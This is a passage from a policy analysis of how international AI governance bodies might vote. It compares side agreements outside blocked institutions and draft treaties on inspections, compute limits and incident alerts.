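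The old panel could hardly have published that first report in the same form. Its eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, worked by consensus, so they had to bargain at length over the wording of any finding that embarrassed either country. But the panel could ask any UN member for information in the Security Council's name, and a government in Africa or South-East Asia could act on its findings without seeming to side with the United States. The new team represents only the United States and ten of its allies and partners, and Russia dismisses it as illegitimate.

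The eleven states have collected and published evidence, as they promised. Neither North Korea nor Russia has changed course, and the Security Council has not restored its panel. The team's research is a reasonable substitute for the panel's, but the team has much less standing.

If an AI body lost its inspectors in the same way, a group of governments could keep testing downloadable models and publishing the results. But many other governments might ignore a report that came only from the developer's rivals.

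### A trade appeal court without the United States

The World Trade Organization used to settle disputes in two stages. A panel ruled on a complaint, and a standing court of seven judges, the Appellate Body, heard appeals. Filling a vacancy on the court required consensus, and the United States blocked every appointment from 2017, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers and created obligations that members had never accepted. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the court cannot hear the appeal.

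In April 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up an interim arrangement for appeals in trade disputes. It uses a clause in the WTO's rules that lets the parties to a dispute agree on arbitration. If a participant loses to another and appeals, three arbitrators from a standing pool hear the case, normally within ninety days, and both sides accept the result as final. By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the EU and its member states separately. Britain and Japan had joined, but the United States and India had not.

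Of the side agreements discussed here, only this one includes strategic rivals that have faced each other in real disputes. The arbitrators have issued few awards, partly because participants have less reason to appeal as a way of stalling when they know the appeal will be decided. The EU won the first award, against Colombia in 2022, over duties on frozen chips, but later complained that Colombia had not properly carried out the ruling. In July 2025 the arbitrators found largely for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that had stopped patent holders from suing abroad. China, which had helped to create the process, did not reject the award.

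The WTO's appeals court "ceased to function" around 2020 and has not recovered, and members missed their own 2024 deadline for fixing it, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by two long-standing observers of the organisation. *TIMELINE* reports views converging only on help for developing countries in using the system, and even there nothing has moved since December 2024. The United States has kept the freedom it wanted, because it can still bring complaints and, when it loses, can still block the ruling by appealing to a court that no longer functions.

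The interim arrangement works because its members never needed the whole WTO's permission. By contrast, 131 members, or 79% of the total, have joined an agreement on making investment easier, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook takes consensus. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) reports that all twelve attempts to add it have failed, at least once because of India alone.

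India objects that deals among some members undermine a system meant for all of them, and that investment is outside the WTO's remit. It also worries about being presented with rules that others wrote, and even some governments that signed the investment deal sympathize. Forty members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group have joined the deal, yet in October 2026 the group put forward a paper that treats such deals mainly as a danger to contain. A coalition writing AI test standards would be wise to check before it starts whether it will eventually need the larger body's approval.

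### Three countries and the machines that make chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips. It could not cut off the supply alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other important tools. Governments would normally coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia could veto them there.

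The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text. Each country then acted under its own law. Japan's rules, which did not name China, required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September.

Three states were enough because so few companies could supply the machines. China, the target of the controls, had no say in them and was not a member that could withdraw. It used the months between the deal and the new rules to buy what it could, and its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. It also funded replacements for foreign tools and restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many in Washington had thought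 possible, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. China still has only a small part of the world's AI computing power, so the controls probably slowed it, but they did not persuade it to accept any limit.

It is hard to check whether the three governments kept their promises, because nobody outside has seen the terms. The public record of compliance is fairly good. The Dutch extended their licensing to older machines in 2024, though ASML complained that the rules had begun to seem more economic than military in purpose. Secrecy made the deal easier to reach, because neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had to admit to joining a campaign against a customer. A secret deal would be a bad model for limits on AI developers, because each side needs to know exactly what the other has accepted.

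Wassenaar survived, but members left out of a side deal like this one learn of the new controls from the official gazette.

### The United States and China on their own

The smallest side agreement has two members. A majority of two is two, so each member keeps a veto and the choice of voting rule makes no difference. Other states lose the power to object. In talks between the United States and China, for example, Russia could not delay the agenda, and an ally of either side could not weaken the text.

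The two governments discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026. Very little of what officials described afterwards exists as a joint written commitment.

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | American announcement after the September summit |
| A need for some "joint guardrails" | President Trump's remarks in November, without details |
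| AI to stay "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks |
| Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent; in no written statement released after the talks |

The September announcement comes from Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two general statements from Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and Bessent's claim from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

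Bessent's version would be the most important if both sides endorsed it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Bessent described a much broader understanding, covering any military decision made with AI, based on a conversation. An official can sincerely report an understanding that the other side remembers differently, and without a text, neither government has made a precise commitment that it could break.

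The incident channel is more promising, even though it places no limits on either country. If an AI agent from one country damaged computers in the other, officials would need to find out quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for nuclear crises in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they had little trust in each other. Their signed memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. No comparable detail about the AI channel is public, so it is too early to say whether either government would use it.

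If Washington and Beijing reached a private understanding, other states would live with the consequences of whatever the two agreed to tolerate, but would have no say in it.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more governments into an agreement that starts from human control of AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep that control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

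So far this is one government's proposal, and no other government has accepted a text. The G20 is a sensible forum in one respect, because it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, and their leaders already meet there. But it brings back the consensus problem, because it has no charter or voting rule and its members normally approve every word of its declarations. Those declarations are also not binding.

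A G20 chair can sometimes get round a member's objection. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the United States boycotted, South Africa announced that leaders had adopted a declaration, although Washington objected and Argentina declined to endorse it. Britain could do the same when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and might get about eighteen members to sign a fairly strong compact. If the United States or China did not sign, the compact would be closer to the Paris AI declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, than to an agreement among rivals.

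Some of the four subjects are also harder to agree on than others. Both powers already speak of human control, which is easy to endorse while nobody has defined it. Independent checks are harder because developers would have to let someone else examine their models. Every state could sign a compact that kept human control but reduced independent checks to a sentence about voluntary good practice, and such a compact could change very little.

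### Whether work-arounds help or harm the main body

Critics argue that work-arounds remove the pressure to reform the main body. The governments that cared most stop pushing for reform once they have their own agreement, which leaves the objector free to block everything else. Defenders reply that an objector can easily ignore a proposal's supporters when they have no alternative. Once they can act without the objector, it may resume negotiating to influence what they do.

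Cluster munitions offer the best evidence for that reply, because the outside process changed the positions of the United States, Russia, China and India. The United States opposed negotiations in the CCW in November 2006. Norway held its first conference outside the CCW in February 2007, and by June the United States had announced that it would support CCW negotiations. By 2011 it was pressing, with support from Russia, China and India, for a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980.

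The protocol came too late to win agreement. About fifty states, most of them supporters of Norway's treaty, refused it because they already had a complete ban and feared that a weaker text would make newer cluster munitions look lawful. The consensus rule let them block it, as it had protected the objectors five years earlier.

Suppose an outside treaty would bring its supporters 6 units of benefit and do the objector 2 units of harm through lost reputation and sales. The objector will now accept any text in the main body that harms it by less than 2, whereas before it would have accepted none that harmed it at all. The supporters would once have accepted almost any text, but they will now give up their treaty only for a text worth more than 6 to them. The two sides can agree only if some text meets both conditions. An outside treaty therefore makes agreement in the main body more likely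 when the treaty would harm the objector a lot and only partly satisfy its supporters.

The trade and North Korea cases fit the arithmetic, since neither work-around hurts the objector much. The United States loses little when other countries arbitrate their disputes with one another, and it has not returned to the Appellate Body since they began. The monitoring team's reports somewhat embarrass Russia, but cutting off its supply of shells would hurt it more. But neither case gives the critics much support. The United States was blocking judges before the interim arrangement existed, and about 130 WTO members, including participants in the arrangement, have kept asking to fill the vacancies. The participants also wrote the arrangement to last only until the Appellate Body works again.

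An objector could benefit from staying out of an agreement to limit advanced AI, because it would gain ground on the powers that restricted their developers. Members could counter this by making membership a condition for something the objector wants, such as chips, data centres or access to their markets. The chip-equipment deal shows that a few states can withhold a vital technology for years. But the United States and its allies hold much of this leverage, so it would be easier to use against China than against the United States.

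## Voting rules in proposals for AI safety institutions

The founders of a new AI body could choose voting rules to suit the disputes it is likely to face, but few proposals address this. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), an influential paper, describes four possible institutions. It says it is "unclear what institutional processes would satisfy the demands of legitimacy and effectiveness" for the one that would set safety standards.

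### Who would vote, and how

The table compares four proposals, one of them in two versions.

| Proposal | Who votes | Votes needed | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Not stated | Not stated | Must join |
| Forum on AI Risk and Resilience | States and large AI companies | Not stated | Invited |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Countries, by money invested; US 52% | Over half; two thirds on major matters | May join, but not as a founder |
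| Superintelligence treaty, first draft | Council of 15 states, one vote each | Over half; two thirds to appoint or dismiss the head | Guaranteed seat, no veto |
| Superintelligence treaty, second draft | Council of the United States and China | Both | One of the two |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power and audit every model above it. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that development paused. The proposal does not say what happens when the institutes disagree. Suppose the British institute wants to pause an American model and the American institute does not. Any member could stop any model if one institute's finding were enough, but a unanimity rule would let the developer's own government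 block the pause.

In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a forum under the G20 in which both states and companies would vote. The forum would issue non-binding standards and review how well members' regulators applied them. States as a group would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote. SCSP doesn't say what share of the total vote a decision would need, so it is unclear who would have a veto.

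The weights can also fail to reflect differences in AI capability. If ten companies qualify with one vote each, the states share twenty votes. Each of the G20's nineteen member countries must get at least one, which leaves only one vote to reflect those differences. Giving each company several votes would fix this, but a country could still gain votes if one of its companies split into two that both qualified.

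SCSP wants China in the forum even if the members deadlock, because China might otherwise form a group of states under its own rules. China has since founded WAICO, so this argument is now much weaker.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan borrows from Intelsat, and the United States would begin with over half the votes, as it did there. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

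The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that follow the project's rules, and 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the votes, just over two thirds.

The result then depends on which version of the plan the founders adopt. In Forethought's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could decide alone when to release a model or which values to train into it.

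Forethought adds physical controls that could matter more than the votes, because they could work even if the United States ignored a vote. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If the engineering allows it, the founders would also hold encrypted parts of each model, which nobody could use unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

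### Two drafts of a superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An early draft treaty accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. Article III of the draft sets up a council of fifteen members, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes. Under Article X, a majority of the council can approve a short-notice inspection, so eight states could send inspectors into the United States or China even if that country voted against it.

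The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drops this. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision, including an inspection. Either can also veto decisions by the technical staff. Scher and colleagues reason that no agreement would be viable without both powers. The change probably makes it more likely that both would join, but it also lets each block an inspection of itself.

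The American and Chinese vetoes in this draft treaty can either restrain AI developers or protect them, depending on the default the treaty sets for when the two disagree. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so if the two disagree, the run doesn't start. If they disagree about a short-notice inspection, the inspection doesn't happen.

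### Reverse consensus and standing mandates

A treaty can change the default by adopting reverse consensus, under which a step goes ahead unless every member objects. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes this way. Under its predecessor, the GATT, the losing government could block a ruling by objecting. Since 1995 a ruling stands unless all members reject it, including the government that won, and they have never done so.

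An automatic step can fail if it depends on another step that a member can block. Automatic decisions at the WTO did not keep its appeal court working, because the United States could still block the appointment of its judges. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspected state must approve inspectors, and both powers must agree on the head of the technical staff, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. If the two powers could not agree on a successor, the post would fall vacant, and the article on appointments does not provide for an acting head.

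A reverse rule can allow members to stop a step without consensus. In a body of twelve, one member can keep a step going under reverse consensus, but it takes four if nine votes are enough to stop it.

The chemical-weapons treaty uses the milder version for its short-notice inspections. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* notes that the council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, and that its discussions cannot delay the inspectors.

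The nuclear test-ban treaty has the opposite default, since an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the chemical-weapons treaty, but the test-ban treaty has never taken effect, even though its voting rule should be easier for a great power to accept. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* notes that the test-ban treaty's short-notice inspections are unavailable because the United States and eight other states have not ratified it. Their reasons have more to do with keeping the option to test than with how the council votes. Still, near-automatic inspection did not keep the three powers out of the chemical-weapons treaty, which they otherwise wanted.

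A standing mandate, which the UN panel on North Korea lacked, also keeps a body running by default until members vote to end it. Letting a qualified majority end the mandate is safest, in case the body goes wrong.

### Matching the rule to the task

The UN's climate panel is a well-known model for **scientific assessment** by consensus. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes how governments and scientists approve the panel's key documents line by line, and every change must fit the scientists' underlying report. Governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. But the panel's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI. Where evidence is limited, a government could more easily insist on deleting a risk that its companies don't want to discuss. If experts decided by majority and published their dissents,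 no government could remove a finding, but governments could dismiss the report more easily.

**Technical standards** change too often for a full council to vote on each one. Staff could set test methods, which a majority of the council could overturn. Forethought cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations thought independent staff made their organisations better at solving problems and consensus rules made them worse. The survey only measured opinions, however, and the study of 30 organisations found that delegation to staff was associated with fewer decisions.

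A treaty could limit the staff's discretion by setting a range in advance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a similar limit for rules built into AI chips, where a small majority could change a setting within fixed bounds but rewriting the whole system would need a larger majority. But small technical changes can have large commercial effects. A government whose companies were harmed by a new test method would want to appeal, which would take time.

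**Inspection** suits an automatic rule best, because the state under suspicion will usually object. The International Atomic Energy Agency can already start a special inspection when it judges its information insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes. In 1993 it requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and, within weeks, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An automatic rule removes the need for a vote, but the state can still refuse to let inspectors in.

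Governments also have good reason to fear automatic inspections, since a rival could use them to collect trade or military secrets. *If Anyone Builds It* caps them at twenty a year in each country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting inspectors examine only a random sample of chips, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. Such a check reveals little about the models and is useless at a site without that equipment.

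**Incident alerts** should not need a vote. If an AI system is attacking hospital computers in one country, staff can warn the others within hours, and requiring a council to approve the warning would only delay it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a staged path to its proposed treaty in which the United States and China open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs before they negotiate any limits. A government embarrassed by an alert might stop reporting incidents. Staff could reduce this risk by withholding the developer's name until the facts are clear, at least where other states can protect themselves without it.

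**Emergency limits** are harder, because acting quickly means trusting one official with a lot of authority. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical staff can tighten the limit on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it, so either power can end it by withholding approval. Either may also be able to block it sooner, because the draft gives each power a general veto over staff decisions and does not clearly suspend that veto during the thirty days.

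If the limit instead stayed in place until both powers agreed to lift it, either one could hold back the other's developers indefinitely. As a compromise, the other members could renew the limit for a few months at a time without the affected state's vote. In a body of twelve, a two-thirds majority of the remaining eleven would be eight votes.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with Security Council vetoes can shield themselves or their allies from sanctions over nuclear violations, and suggests that AI bodies should prevent this. Baruch's veto clause tried to solve the same problem. Under majority voting, a body could publish a finding that a major power broke the rules, but it could hardly make that power accept a penalty. If the power ignored the penalty, governments might also take the body's other decisions less seriously.

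Hardware could make some penalties automatic. Scher and colleagues mention chips that run only while several governments keep approving their licences, so a state that left the treaty would lose the use of its chips. The voting rule for renewing licences would then determine who could shut down a state's data centres. If renewal needed every government's approval, any one government could shut down another's data centres by doing nothing. If it needed *k* of *n* votes, a large enough coalition could do the same.

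*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that major states will negotiate enough votes to block new rules for chips with these guarantees. Those votes would protect a state against new rules but wouldn't help it renew its licences, because renewal requires other governments to vote yes.

### A forbidden training run

Suppose a body has twelve members, including the United States and China, and all have agreed to a limit on the size of training runs. Staff notice unusual power use and chip purchases at a data centre that one of these two powers hosts but never declared, and they report a probable run above the limit. The host and one ally object to an inspection, two members abstain, and eight members, including the other power, want to send inspectors.

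In the weighted version, the two powers each hold 25% of the votes and the others each hold 5%. In the automatic version, a staff report triggers the inspection unless nine members vote to stop it.

| Rule | Can the body decide? | Would the host admit inspectors? | Would it have joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No | No, except on a visit it controls | Yes |
| Vetoes for the two powers | No | No, except on a visit it controls | Yes |
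| Two thirds of all members | Yes, with exactly eight votes | Probably not | Doubtful |
| 85% of weighted votes | No; supporters hold 60% | No, except on a visit it controls | Yes, with over 15% of votes |
| Automatic inspection | It has no decision to take | Possibly, after a dispute over access | Possibly, if its rival accepted the same terms |

The first two rules both fail because the host can block the inspection. If the data centre were in one of the other ten states, that state could block an inspection under consensus but not under the two-veto rule. The weighted vote also fails, because even if all eleven other members supported the inspection, their 75% of the votes would not be enough to approve it.

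Under a two-thirds rule, one more abstention would have defeated the inspection. Both powers would therefore pressure uncommitted members, as the United States did before the shipping vote. The host could also dismiss the result as political, and the records of Syria and Iran suggest that an outvoted state would still refuse access. A government that foresaw such a vote would hesitate to join, especially if it expected its rival to have more allies on the council.

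Under the automatic rule, the host has to commit to more at the start, because it agrees to the procedure before it knows which side of an inspection it will be on. Less is required of the other members later, since nobody has to vote against a great power. The host might still refuse an inspection, but the other members would learn more from that refusal than from an objection under consensus, where a member has the right to object and risks little by doing so.

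Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that the report is correct. Under consensus, a guilty host objects 95% of the time, and an innocent one objects 60% of the time to protect its secrets. After an objection, the chance that the host is guilty is

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 40%.

Under the automatic inspection rule, a host that refuses an inspection breaks the treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that a guilty host would refuse 70% of the time and an innocent one 10%. If the chance of guilt was 30% beforehand, a refusal raises it to 75%. This would give other governments stronger grounds for cutting off the host's chip supply or ending their own restraint, so the rule can be useful even if inspectors never get in.

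The latest MIRI draft, by contrast, keeps inspectors at declared data centres, so inspecting a run there would need no new vote. If the host blocked inspection of an undeclared site, the treaty would allow any member with credible evidence to act alone, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

The council reviews each such action afterwards, but it can condemn one only by consensus, so a power that ordered a strike could block its own condemnation. This is a dangerous gap in the draft. If the evidence were ambiguous, an inspection would be the obvious way to avoid a conflict, but the host's veto would rule it out.

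Either power might also refuse to join on these terms. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. States will obey a mixed rule, with unanimity on grave matters and majorities on technical ones, out of self-interest. This suggests starting with automatic checks that reveal little. Governments could extend the checks to undeclared sites once both powers had experience with the simpler ones.

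### Deciding before the run is over

An international body can make the correct decision too late to stop a banned training run. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, chips would reach the limit in the following times:

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
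| 16, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring | About four years |
| 1,600 | About 15 days |
| 16,000 | About 35 hours |

The draft's dispute procedure gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then approves an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to open the site. A developer with 16,000 chips could reach the limit before the first deadline, and inspectors would arrive to find a finished model that someone could already have copied elsewhere.

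The MIRI draft is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it imitates. Under the convention, a state that has asked the council to clear up a doubt can request a special session of all members if the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent. Even the convention's short-notice inspections would struggle to catch a 35-hour run unless monitoring had detected it at the start. Speed therefore depends more on monitoring and on who can order a pause than on how the council votes. The MIRI draft lets staff order a pause in a monitored run, but its general veto over staff decisions seems to let the host cancel the order.

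The same problem arises more slowly with standards. Testers reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A body that met only once a year, like the UN's AI Dialogue, would have to write rules for models it had never seen or leave the details to staff.

A fixed limit also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run just under the limit would, after one year, produce a model that would have needed three times as much computing power when the limit was set, and after three years, 27 times as much.

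Proposals differ widely on how often to revise the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that one draft treaty would have members review it at least once a year, while other researchers suggest every couple of months. At the estimated rate, the effective limit would loosen by about 20% in two months. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods to slow this loosening, and it lets staff propose tighter limits. But if either power blocks a change, the limit keeps loosening, so a state that wants weaker rules can get them without proposing any change.

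A treaty could reverse this default too, by cutting the limit to a third each year unless members voted to stop the cut. But progress is uneven, so a fixed schedule could be too lax after a sudden advance and too strict during a slow period. Scher and colleagues cite one invention, the design behind today's language models, that alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress. Developers' governments would probably ask for the right to stop the cuts, and if either power could do so alone, each would again have a veto over lowering the limit.

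Founders also cannot count on adding inspections later. The International Atomic Energy Agency got its model agreement on inspections only thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports Robinson's proposal that the United States and China begin talks immediately and set up an international AI agency by 2028. On the same timetable, that agency would not have inspection rules until 2041.
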